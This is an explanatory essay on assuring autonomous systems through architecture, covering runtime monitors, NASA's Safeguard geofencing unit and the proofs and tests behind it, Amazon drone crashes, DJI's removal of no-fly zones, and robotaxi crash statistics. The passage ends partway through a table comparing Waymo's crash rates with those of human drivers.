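# Geofences, runtime monitors and switchable adaptation: bounding the risk of autonomous systems by architecture

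## Why autonomous systems are hard to assure, and what architecture offers

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out its own actions without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery drones, self-driving cars and warehouse robots. The category has no sharp boundary, and the Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), a professional network for safety engineers, deliberately left "autonomous" undefined in its guidance. It used examples instead, including a program that sorts medical images into benign and malignant. Many autonomous systems contain a component, often a neural network, whose behaviour nobody can fully check in advance.

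Engineers can still limit the harm such a component does. A geofence is a spatial boundary that the system must stay inside or outside, and a mechanism that enforces it. A runtime monitor checks the system as it operates and hands control to a simpler component when the system gets close to danger. Switchable adaptation lets a system adjust itself during use, but only under set conditions. All three are part of the system's architecture, which is how its components are arranged and which of them have authority over the others.

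### Four words for checking a system

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines assurance as justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that a system functions as intended with limited vulnerability to uncertainty, hazards and threats. Because the confidence must be justified, a drone that is safe still lacks assurance if nobody can show it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) requires the confidence to apply within a defined scope of operation and to last throughout the system's life. An assurance case is the structured argument and evidence for that confidence.

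Three related terms cover narrower work. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. If a drone must stop within 50 metres of receiving a command, engineers verify that it does. Validation determines whether the system meets its users' needs, such as whether 50 metres is the right stopping distance over a street of houses. A system can pass verification and fail validation if its requirements are wrong. Certification compares the system with a set of criteria for its class, usually on behalf of a regulator.

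### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Commercial aviation has the best-known safety target. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration advises makers of transport aeroplanes that a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". This means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The figure does not apply to small drones, but it shows how much testing a demanding target can require.

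If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. At any higher rate, n failure-free hours would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Under the rule, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than a target λ, a tester therefore needs about 3/λ failure-free hours.

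| Severity of failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (significantly reduced safety margins) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| Hazardous (serious or fatal injury to a few people) | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to reach the last row, and a single failure in that time would spoil the result. Amazon reports that its MK30 delivery drone flew 1,070 hours over more than 6,300 flights. Even if there had been no serious failures in those hours, which the company does not say, they would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about one in 357 hours.

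Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, gave the classic statement of the problem in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy of the system until it failed would take an expected 1.14 million years. Testing ten thousand copies at once until the first failure would still take an expected 114 years.

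Butler and Finelli also ruled out two ways around this problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a growth curve to data from six experimental programs and found that uncovering the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions (3p², with p = 10⁻⁶). At one execution per second, the system would fail about once in a hundred million hours, but if the failures are not independent, it could fail as often as once in a hundred hours.

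The calculation therefore depends entirely on the assumption that failures are independent, and the evidence is against it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, and the experimenters rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. People who work separately still make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The finding is directly relevant to runtime monitors, because one fault might disable both a monitor and the component it guards, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

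The justification for flying on software rests largely on knowing how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing provides much more assurance when it starts from well-founded confidence. If reviews, analysis and proof already give strong grounds for thinking that a program has no serious faults, failure-free hours of testing need only address the remaining doubt. The FAA similarly treats numerical analysis as a supplement to engineering judgement and relies on "development assurance", the planned work of finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation.

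### What learning and adaptation take away

Learned components weaken that prior confidence. In conventional safety-critical software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Training a neural network produces many numerical weights, and no particular group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "keep away from people". Bloomfield and Rushby hold that classical assurance needs near-complete understanding of critical components, and that this is infeasible for machine learning.

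That is a little too strong for very small networks. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA and Honeywell for the FAA, describes a network that estimated the fuel in an aircraft's tanks. Its developers trained it, froze it, and then showed mathematically that its output stayed bounded and well behaved between the test points. But a fuel gauge has few inputs and one right answer, while nobody can write down the right answer for every scene a drone's camera might capture.

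Adaptive behaviour makes assurance harder still, because the system keeps updating its own parameters after testing ends. A flight controller might change how sharply it moves the control surfaces as it measures the aircraft's response. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that such parameters can take infinitely many values even within a narrow permitted range, so no test campaign covers them all. Testers also don't know what output to compare the actual one with, because the expected output depends on an internal state that has evolved through learning and that they cannot observe.

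Software updates make assurance harder because failure-free hours count only for the version that flew them. After a change, the count returns to zero unless engineers can show that the old evidence still applies. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes two crashes linked to an update. On 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone returning to its pad in light rain at Amazon's Oregon test range cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. According to documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, a software update had made the drones' lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, more prone to false readings in rain. The software registered a landing and shut down the motors. A copy of the accident record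 for one of the drones, RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

The case shows that autonomous systems can be hard to assure even without machine learning. It also exposes a weakness in the 3/n bound, which holds only for conditions like those of the test, so test hours in dry weather provide little evidence about the failure rate in rain. The two drones were also not independent trials, because they ran the same software in the same weather.

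Accounts differ on what might have prevented the crashes. The earlier model, the MK27, had two metal switches on its underside that closed on contact with the ground. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed, so a wrong lidar reading could not have shut down the motors by itself. Amazon had removed the switches from the MK30. The company calls the reporting misleading and says it found ways to replicate the removed sensors. It also says it now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident. Both the missing switches and the fix concern the system's architecture, specifically how its parts check one another.

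### The architectural answer

The FAA's guidance tells aircraft designers to assume that any single element will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the result is not catastrophic. Under this guidance, a group of failures counts as one "single failure" unless the designer can show that they are independent. The Safety Critical Systems Club applies similar thinking to autonomous systems. In its account, work on an individual computation mostly prevents faults, while work on the surrounding architecture mostly helps the system tolerate them. In 2020 the club moved its objectives for adaptation from the computation level to the architecture level.

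Suppose a learned planner chooses the path of a delivery drone with roughly the MK30's performance, a speed of about 67 miles an hour and a range of 7.5 miles from its launch point. The planner is the primary controller, the capable but not fully verified component that normally runs the system. The designers set a boundary on where the drone may fly, perhaps a circle around the depot that excludes a nearby school and airfield. A runtime monitor compares the drone's position, speed and proposed commands with the limits. If a command would carry the drone into danger, the monitor switches control to a recovery function, a simpler and better-verified behaviour such as flying a fixed route home or descending to a clear landing site.

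The drone might also be able to retune its flight controls after losing a propeller. The designers add a switch that keeps the controls at fixed, tested settings until a fault detector triggers adaptation. The new settings must stay within a range set beforehand, and if they leave it, the drone returns to the tested settings. Wilkinson and colleagues studied such a triggered design and concluded that using adaptive systems safely requires constraints on the architecture and on the permitted adaptation.

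Existing drones have some of this machinery. Amazon says that its testers disable the MK30's primary flight computer in mid-mission to verify that a backup can take over and bring the drone home. But a backup that runs the same program as the primary computer protects against hardware failure while repeating any programming error, so it is not necessarily a recovery function in the sense used here.

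Hobbs and colleagues use the term "runtime assurance" for the combination of a primary controller, a monitor and a recovery function. The primary controller can be a person, such as the F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

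The arrangement is attractive because it separates safety from performance. The monitor and recovery function only have to keep the drone safe, not deliver parcels quickly, so they can be simple enough to verify. Hobbs and colleagues add that this verification gets no harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the primary controller changes. That would be very useful to a company that updates its planner every month, but engineers can skip the repeat verification only if the update doesn't change anything the monitor depends on. A monitor that relied on the MK30's lidar for height would have registered the same false landing as the rest of the drone. Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance should increase confidence in safety, but does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

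### Acting before the limit

A monitor that acts only after the system has broken a rule acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in the constraint set, which contains all states in which no safety limit is currently being broken. But it is certain to crash, so it has left the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can still be kept inside the constraint set for all future time.

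A braking car illustrates how much the two sets differ. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, about what good tyres manage on a dry road, it needs a distance of v²/(2 × 8) to stop from speed v. From 100 miles an hour (44.7 metres per second), that is 125 metres. At two feet from the wall, the car is in the safe set only if it is moving at about 7 miles an hour or less. A wet road lengthens the stopping distance and so shrinks the safe set, even though the wall and the rule against hitting it have not changed. The safe set depends on what the recovery function can physically do, and engineers compute it from a model of the vehicle. If the real vehicle differs enough from the model, the guarantee no longer holds.

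At 217 feet with its propellers stopped, the first of the Oregon drones had broken no limit on height or location, but it was going to hit the ground unless something restored thrust within about four seconds. A useful monitor has to intervene while the recovery function can still succeed, and choosing that moment is the central design problem of runtime assurance.

If the boundary, the monitor with its recovery function, and the switch that controls adaptation all work, the drone's planner could be opaque, recently updated and occasionally wrong without anyone being hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think engineers should aim for something like this. They object that attention has drifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when they believe assurance requires the opposite. But they conceded in an earlier paper that a guard on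 a road vehicle may need machine learning to perceive other traffic, which would put an unverified component inside the safeguard. Can most of the safety case for an autonomous system rest on its architecture, and how much must still rest on the learned component?

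## How a geofence is computed and enforced

Enforcing a geofence takes six steps. Before a flight, the operator loads a map of the boundary. Once the vehicle is moving, the system repeatedly estimates its position, tests that position against the boundary, and predicts how far the vehicle would travel if an intervention began immediately. When little margin remains, the system issues a warning, and it intervenes if the vehicle does not respond. An error at any step can let the vehicle cross the boundary.

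NASA's Langley Research Center has published work on all six steps. Its engineers built Safeguard, a small unit that rides on a drone and ends the flight if the drone is about to cross a boundary. *SAFEGUARD*, a 2016 paper by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, presents the design. A companion project, PolyCARP, provides software that checks whether a position is inside a boundary.

### Drawing the zone

A keep-in zone encloses the area where the vehicle may go, and a keep-out zone encloses an area it may not enter, such as an airfield. An operator using Safeguard loads one keep-in zone and as many keep-out zones as the flight needs. Each zone is a polygon with a minimum and maximum altitude.

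An altitude limit needs a reference point. US rules for small drones limit height to 400 feet above the ground, but the ground's elevation changes along the flight path. If an operator measures a 400-foot ceiling from a hilltop launch site, a drone at that ceiling is 500 feet above a valley floor 100 feet below the site.

Because the Earth is curved, software can join two corners of a polygon in more than one way. In *Map Projection Induced Variations in Locations of Polygon Geofence Edges*, Neeley and Narkawicz (2017) calculated how far the choice moves the boundary. If software treats latitude and longitude as a flat grid, a side 15 nautical miles (28 kilometres) long can lie about 30 metres from the shortest path between its ends. At 25 nautical miles, the gap reaches 85 metres or more. NASA's systems instead project the corners onto a plane that touches the Earth near the flight. Neeley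 and Narkawicz proved that, with this method, a 15-nautical-mile side stays within 0.44 metres of the shortest path if its ends are within 100 nautical miles of the point of contact. The proof treats the Earth as a perfect sphere, but their estimate for a more realistic shape was also about half a metre. The choice of method matters mainly for large zones, because even the flat grid is off by only 14 centimetres on a side one nautical mile long.

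Some geofences move or apply only some of the time. *Dynamic risk management using geofences* (Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, 2021), University of York guidance, sorts them into static, dynamic, periodic and conditional types. In a factory, a static geofence can mark an area that robots or people must not enter, while cameras and lidar detect intruders and trigger a warning light, an alarm or a phone message. Its most detailed example is a quarry where driverless haulers carry stone. The loading point is a static zone that admits one hauler at a time. In one scenario, a second hauler reached the entrance while the first was still loading. A central server signalled it to queue, sent the first hauler away once it was full, and only then let the second one in.

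Dynamic zones move with the machines. Each hauler has a capsule-shaped zone with two ranges. An obstacle in the outer, yellow range makes the hauler slow down or stop, and the inner, red range marks its emergency stopping distance. When one hauler's brakes failed, the system closed the area around it and ordered the other haulers out of its path, including any standing at the loading point. Periodic zones apply at set times and can halt the haulers during a site visit or leave only the parking areas open at the end of the day. Conditional zones depend on some other fact. For example, a vehicle may join a platoon only if its speed matches that of the vehicles already in it.

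Unlike the other zones, static zones need no outside information, so they still confine a hauler if the server sends it the wrong route. A moving zone is only as current as the last message about the other vehicle. Javed and colleagues developed their zones and commands in a Volvo Construction Equipment simulator, which is a reasonable way to check the logic but does not test the radio links or brakes in a real quarry.

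### Testing a position against the boundary

The usual test for whether a drone is inside a polygon is ray casting. The software draws a line from the drone in a fixed direction, say due north, and counts how many sides of the polygon the line crosses. If the count is odd, the drone is inside, and if it is even, the drone is outside. A line that passes exactly through a corner touches two sides, and a program that doesn't handle this case may count two crossings where the line crossed the boundary only once, which would flip the drone's status.

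A second test uses the winding number, which measures how many times the boundary goes around the drone. The software divides the map into four quadrants centred on the drone, then follows the boundary from corner to corner. It adds 1 when a side leads into the next quadrant anticlockwise and subtracts 1 when the move is clockwise. A side between opposite quadrants adds 2 if it passes anticlockwise around the drone and subtracts 2 if it passes clockwise. A side within one quadrant counts 0. For a drone in the middle of a square, the four sides give 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the drone is inside. For a drone well to the east of the square, they give 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so it is outside.

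NASA's *PolyCARP* is an open-source package that draws on both methods. It supplies the geofencing for ICAROUS, NASA's research software for small autonomous aircraft. *The MINERVA Software Development Process* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, 2018) describes how PolyCARP handles the awkward cases. It shifts the polygon's corners slightly so that the ray does not pass too close to one. It also checks each polygon before use. The corners must run anticlockwise, non-adjacent sides must be at least a small distance apart, and no corner may be sharper than three degrees. PolyCARP uses separate tests for whether a position is "definitely in" or "definitely out", so a doubtful position can fail both.

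The team wrote the algorithms in PVS, a system in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved, among other things, that the crossing test is correct for every position and side, and that the side the software picks as nearest to the drone is the nearest. They then translated the algorithms by hand into ordinary programming languages and compared the results on 500 polygons with 200 points each. They placed many of those points on or near corners and sides, where errors were most likely.

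The comparison exposed four bugs. Two came from loops that stopped one step early and so missed the last item in the list. In one test, the drone should have moved about two metres to leave a forbidden zone, but the faulty code directed it to a point almost 700 metres away. The proofs were sound, but they covered the algorithm rather than the code that runs on the drone. After the repairs, the comparison found no differences.

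Rounding is a subtler problem. Computers store most numbers to about 16 digits, and a tiny error can make a program take the wrong branch. *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, by Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, gives an example of a point almost exactly on a boundary for which exact arithmetic yields a winding number of 0 and a computer yields 4. An error that small in position hardly matters to a drone, but the paper also shows that the count for a single side can be wrong when the drone is far from the boundary. PolyCARP's developers had conjectured that such errors cancel out over the whole polygon, but nobody had proved it.

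Moscato and colleagues therefore generated a new version in C, a language common in embedded computers, that returns a warning whenever rounding could change the outcome. They proved that any other answer it gives matches the exact algorithm's. The geofence's builder must still decide how the drone responds to a warning, and the safe choice is to treat it as a breach. The researchers also proved only that the exact algorithm agrees with another algorithm, because a proof from the mathematical definition of "inside" would need some difficult topology. That limitation matters little in practice, and the boundary test is probably the best-assured step in the chain.

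### How wide the buffer must be

A drone can still be inside the geofence but unable to stop before crossing it, like the car two feet from the wall. The system therefore has to act at some distance from the boundary, called the buffer.

Suppose a drone flies straight at a boundary at speed v. The monitor and the controls need a time t to react, and in that time the drone covers v × t. It then brakes at a constant rate a. Its speed falls to zero in v/a seconds, and its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). Finally, the estimated position may be wrong by a distance e. Adding the three gives the buffer:

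buffer = v × t + v²/(2a) + e

At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking of 5 metres per second squared and a position error of 3 metres, the buffer is 7.5 + 22.5 + 3 = 33 metres. At 30 metres per second, about the speed of Amazon's MK30, it is 15 + 90 + 3 = 108 metres. Doubling the speed more than triples the buffer because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Designers can also use the formula to find a speed limit. If a site has room for only a 20-metre buffer, the same drone must approach the boundary at no more than about 10.8 metres per second.

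The formula assumes that the drone holds a steady speed during the delay, which is optimistic if the autopilot has failed. If a faulty autopilot accelerates towards the boundary at 4 metres per second squared during the half-second delay, the drone covers 8 metres instead of 7.5 and starts to brake from 17 metres per second. This increases the buffer from 33 metres to 40. A buffer around another moving vehicle must cover both vehicles' stopping distances, so two drones approaching head-on, each with a 33-metre stopping distance, would need 66 metres between them.

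Braking also requires a working controller and motors, and these may be what has failed. A cruder enforcer cuts power to the motors and lets the drone fall. Ignoring drag and wind, a fall from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. From 100 metres that is about 4.5 seconds, during which a drone moving at 15 metres per second travels about 68 metres forward. The distances in the table also include the same delay and position error as before.

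| Speed | Buffer if the drone brakes | Buffer if motors stop at 30 m altitude | Buffer if motors stop at 100 m altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 8 m | 18 m | 28 m |
| 15 m/s | 33 m | 48 m | 78 m |
| 30 m/s | 108 m | 92 m | 153 m |

Cutting the motors usually takes more room. The exception in the table is the fast, low drone, because the horizontal distance covered in a fall grows only in proportion to speed. Cutting the motors also wrecks the drone, but it gives the designer a recovery function that depends on little more than a severed cable and gravity.

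Fixed-wing aircraft are harder to stop by either method because they cannot hover and may glide a long way without power. Dill and colleagues suggest forcing the control surfaces to extreme positions so that the aircraft comes down quickly. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2021) instead presents a formally verified algorithm that predicts a violation and selects a safe manoeuvre.

### Safeguard on the ground and in the air

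Dill and colleagues justify cutting the motors with two claims. Losing a drone is not in itself a catastrophe, because nobody is aboard. And if a drone reliably stays in an area where it can do little harm, engineers can relax many of the other requirements on it. Both claims depend on what lies under the keep-in zone, because the drone comes down there. The argument is strong over uninhabited farmland but fails over a busy street, however well the geofence works.

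Safeguard has its own processor, position sensors and battery, and it takes no input from the drone's other systems during flight. One of its two control outputs warns the autopilot, which can then turn back, and the other goes to a separate device that ends the flight. At start-up both outputs signal a violation, and they change only when Safeguard has enough evidence that the drone is where it should be. A drone with a badly configured unit therefore cannot take off.

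The unit continually calculates ε, the greatest distance the drone could travel after termination. If the drone comes within ε of the boundary, Safeguard ends the flight. The warning comes earlier, at a distance of ε multiplied by a factor greater than 1 that the operator chooses. For the drone in the table, flying at 15 metres per second and 30 metres altitude, ε is 48 metres. A factor of 1.5 puts the warning 72 metres from the boundary, which leaves the autopilot 24 metres to respond before termination. As the drone slows, ε shrinks and the termination line moves closer to the boundary, so a drone that responds to the warning can avoid termination.

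In ground tests with one keep-in zone and three keep-out zones, the boundary check classified all of a million random points correctly. Random points rarely fall on a corner, so this is a weaker test than PolyCARP's deliberately awkward ones, but the Safeguard team had also verified its boundary functions in PVS. Young, Dill and colleagues report in a second paper, *SAFEGUARD*, that the software then met NASA's Class B standard, which applies to mission-critical spacecraft without crew. There was less assurance for the hardware, because several parts were off-the-shelf products with no reliability estimates.

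Young and colleagues flew Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone over the Langley campus. In one series of tests, they left it unconnected to the controls and flew the drone across the same boundary many times to check where the signals came. They found no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, the drone flew at 8 metres per second, 30 metres up, towards a road junction inside a keep-out zone. The autopilot responded to the warning by backing away, then approached twice more. The drone was slower on these later approaches, so the warning came closer to the zone. The team then simulated an autopilot that did not respond to warnings, and Safeguard's termination signal made the drone land before it reached the junction. They used a landing to spare the aircraft, but a controlled landing needs working flight controls, so this was an easier case than a real loss of control.

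Dill and colleagues report that an early prototype ended test flights by cutting power to the motors. Detailed measurements of such falls came later, in preparation for a drone competition. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights totaling four hours in the air. The team connected Safeguard to a small explosive cutter on the motors' power cable. The termination signal only switched a light in six flights, triggered the cutting of a dummy wire in two, and triggered the cutting of the real one in two.

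The first of these two motor cuts is the more informative because Safeguard contained a fault that nobody had staged. The team meant to fly a six-rotor drone towards the south-west boundary, but when the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone surged upwards, went into an emergency landing mode and drifted west on an 8-knot wind. The safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the motors before the drone reached the western boundary, and it came down inside the geofence. The second drone flew towards the boundary as planned, lost power at about 28 metres and fell into a net, also inside the geofence.

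The termination signal worked all ten times, counting the lights and the dummy wires. With 95% confidence, ten successes rule out only a failure rate above about one in four. The flights mainly show that the parts work together, so most of the confidence in Safeguard has to come from its simplicity and the proofs.

Both drones landed farther from the point where they lost power than a drag-free calculation predicts. The first landed about 18 metres away, 6.1 metres farther than predicted, and the second about 15 metres away, 3.1 metres farther. Each drone had the wind behind it, and its propellers still gave some lift as they spun down. These effects more than offset drag, which would otherwise have shortened the distance. The drag-free figures in the table are therefore not safe upper limits.

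### How geofences fail, and the remedies

Geuther and colleagues estimated that wind carried their drones about 0.57 metres farther per knot in a fall from 30 metres. For the competition's limit of 15 knots that is 8.6 metres, and they set a fixed allowance of 10 metres. The allowance would have to grow with altitude, because the wind pushes the drone throughout a longer fall. Their drones stopped accelerating at about 16 or 17 metres per second, so a fall from 100 metres takes roughly 7 seconds, instead of the 4.5 it would take if they kept accelerating freely. Other remedies are to set the buffer for the worst wind in the forecast, and to forbid take-off above a set wind speed.

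The allowance reduces the space available for flying. The first site planned for the competition had a flying area 50 metres square, with the boundary at least 27 metres away on every side. Even with a top speed of 5 metres per second, the drones could use less than a quarter of the ground inside the geofence.

**Satellite positioning errors.** A receiver calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. Buildings and trees can block or weaken those signals, and a signal that bounces off a wall arrives late, making the satellite seem farther away. Some remedies are simple. Geuther and colleagues moved Safeguard's antennas from a tray under the drone to its upper deck, which cut the position error, apparently by a factor of about five horizontally and two vertically. Receivers can also check redundant satellites against one another and use correction signals.

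Motion sensors can fill short gaps by adding up the drone's accelerations, but their errors build quickly. An accelerometer with a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the estimated position out by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds, which is within the 3 metres allowed in the worked example. After a minute the position is out by 90 metres, more than the whole 33-metre buffer.

**Jamming and spoofing.** A jammer drowns out the satellite signals, while a spoofer broadcasts false ones that make the receiver calculate a wrong position. Jamming is easier to detect because the signal disappears. In the competition set-up, Safeguard ended the flight if either of its two GPS sources failed or if they disagreed too much. This protects the boundary, but it also lets anyone with a jammer bring the drone down, which is tolerable only over empty ground.

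Comparing two GPS sources can reveal a broken receiver, but it may not detect spoofing, because both receivers can pick up the same false signals and give the same wrong position. If that position is hundreds of metres off, no reasonable buffer is large enough. The remedy is a second position source that does not use satellites. For its tests, NASA chose Locata, a commercial system of ground transmitters that provides positions within their range, which suits a fixed site such as a quarry or a test range. In 2016, Dill and colleagues knew of no dependable enough alternative for drones that roam more widely, but they left room in the design for one.

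Even a geofence check that works perfectly can give the wrong answer if its map is wrong or out of date, for example if it uses last year's airport boundary. Safeguard's designers took their solution from airliners, whose navigation data must meet standards for accuracy, completeness and timeliness. The standards also require evidence that the data were not corrupted on the way to the aircraft, and a record of every change so that an auditor can trace a boundary point back to its origin.

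Those checks end at take-off, and Safeguard's boundaries do not change during a flight. If the authorities close the airspace over a fire while the drone is in the air, Safeguard will not enforce the new zone. Accepting updates in flight would solve this, but it would also give faulty or malicious data a way into the device, and Safeguard's safety depends partly on having no such route. Short flights with up-to-date maps are a reasonable compromise, and the autopilot can still receive the update.

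Most geofences on commercial drones run on the autopilot's own processor and use the same position data. One hardware fault can then disable both the autopilot and the boundary meant to contain it, which is called a common-cause failure. Bad geofence data can also make a healthy autopilot misbehave. Safeguard addresses these problems with a separate processor, sensors and battery, and with optical isolators on its outputs that keep electrical signals from travelling back into the unit. In the competition flights, however, Safeguard's two position sources and the drone's autopilot all relied on GPS, so a strong enough disturbance of the satellite signals could have caused position errors in all of them at once.

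## What limits on place and conditions have achieved in use

Safeguard's test flights showed that a geofence can stop a drone, but could not show whether boundaries reduce harm once thousands of people use a product every day. The ideal comparison would be between two similar fleets, one with a boundary and one without. The closest available evidence comes from a drone maker that removed its boundary, robotaxis that have always had one, and driver-assistance systems that owners could switch on almost anywhere.

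### A drone maker drops its no-fly zones

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, introduced geofencing in 2013. Fortune (2015) explained that a DJI drone near a no-fly zone warned the pilot through an app and would not enter the zone. In January 2025, DJI removed the block in the United States. Its app now displays the FAA's maps, and the former restricted zones have become "enhanced warning zones". According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, pilots still see a warning near airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, but they can continue flying.

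DJI had begun the same change in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France a year earlier. It says that it built the system when drones were new and there were few formal rules. Since then, aviation authorities have drawn their own maps, and many drones now broadcast their identity and position through a function called Remote ID, which makes offenders easier to find. DJI adds that the operator should have final responsibility. The argument about maps is good, because a private company's no-fly zones may not match the law. Remote ID is a weaker substitute for the geofence, because it helps police find a pilot who has already flown over a fire, whereas the geofence could have prevented the flight.

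Critics doubted that pilots would obey a warning. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) pointed out that a pilot can bypass the warning, and cited a recent collision between a DJI drone and an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles fires. But that collision happened under the old policy, which did not prevent it. Investigators were already looking for the drone's operator when DJI announced the change, according to EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes “Geo-Fencing” From DJI Drones In The U.S*.

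Nobody can yet say whether removing the barrier made incursions more common. A count of incursions before and after January 2025 would be better evidence than one collision, but the US government has no comprehensive database of drone incidents, according to a proposed FAA rule on drone flights (2026). Even with such a database, an analyst would need to know how many flights took place and how many drones had the new maps, which operators had to install by pressing "Update".

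### A legal boundary around critical sites

The same FAA proposal, published in May 2026, would let the owners of refineries, chemical plants, state prisons and other critical sites apply to restrict flights overhead. Congress had ordered such a process ten years earlier. Under a standard restriction, operators who fly under certain FAA rules could still cross the site if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and crossed in the shortest practicable time. A stricter version, for sites that face a credible threat, would require permission from both the responsible agency and the FAA.

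None of these conditions prevents a drone from entering. The FAA describes the restriction as a legal designation that creates no physical boundary and gives the site's owner no authority to set up a geofence. It is enforced through civil and criminal penalties, which makes it cheap. The FAA estimates that it would cost $21 million to $31 million a year if more than 9,000 sites take part, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site.

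The proposal rests on the FAA's belief that most operators who fly near such sites do not realise the risk and would stay away if they knew. If that is right, a clear map and a warning would prevent most incursions, which would also support DJI's decision. In its press release, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule*, the agency calls the restriction an effective tool to deter unauthorised flights, but in the proposal it concedes that the restriction would not necessarily deter operators who wilfully break the rules or intend harm.

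The FAA's examples include a drone recovered near a Pennsylvania electrical substation in 2020, trailing a thick copper wire that could have caused a short circuit. They also include about 150 arrests that Georgia announced in 2024 over an alleged scheme to fly contraband into prisons by drone. Both date from when DJI still enforced its no-fly zones, but the FAA does not give the make of the drones, so the cases are not evidence that DJI's geofence failed. They still show the limit of a barrier that one manufacturer builds into its own products, because a smuggler can buy a different drone.

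### Where a robotaxi may drive

The data on robotaxis are much better, because US operators must report their crashes and one company, Alphabet's Waymo, also publishes its mileage. A robotaxi drives without a person at the wheel, but only within its operational design domain, the places and conditions its makers designed it for.

Waymo restricts its cars to certain types of road within a service area, which in the San Francisco region was for years roughly the city itself. Its driverless cars used no freeways from 2021 to 2024, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the fleet travels only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Excluding the fastest roads also limited speed, because the cars are designed to obey speed limits.

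Restricting a service to certain weather is harder than restricting it to certain places, because weather can change during a ride. Waymo's main cities get almost no snow, so its cars there largely avoid that hazard. For other weather hazards the operator must halt the service, as Waymo did in Atlanta when its cars could not handle flooding, according to a headline in Claims Journal (2026). Cars already on the road then have to find a safe place to stop, which can also go wrong.

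These limits are easier to enforce than DJI's were because the company that sets them also runs the vehicles. A passenger who wants to go beyond the service area cannot overrule the car. Owners of drones and private cars have more freedom, and the manufacturers have commercial reasons not to restrict it.

### What the crash studies compare

The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. To allow for this difference, the researchers read 736 crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. Only 22% of the reports described such a crash, including 64 involving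 driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now runs through June 2026. It concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which are harder to miss. Insurance claims are a third measure, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of them.

| Source | Waymo's driverless miles | Comparison group | Difference per mile |
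|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | All drivers in the same urban areas and years, without freeways | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Drivers in the same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Insurance study | 25.3 million | General driving population | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |

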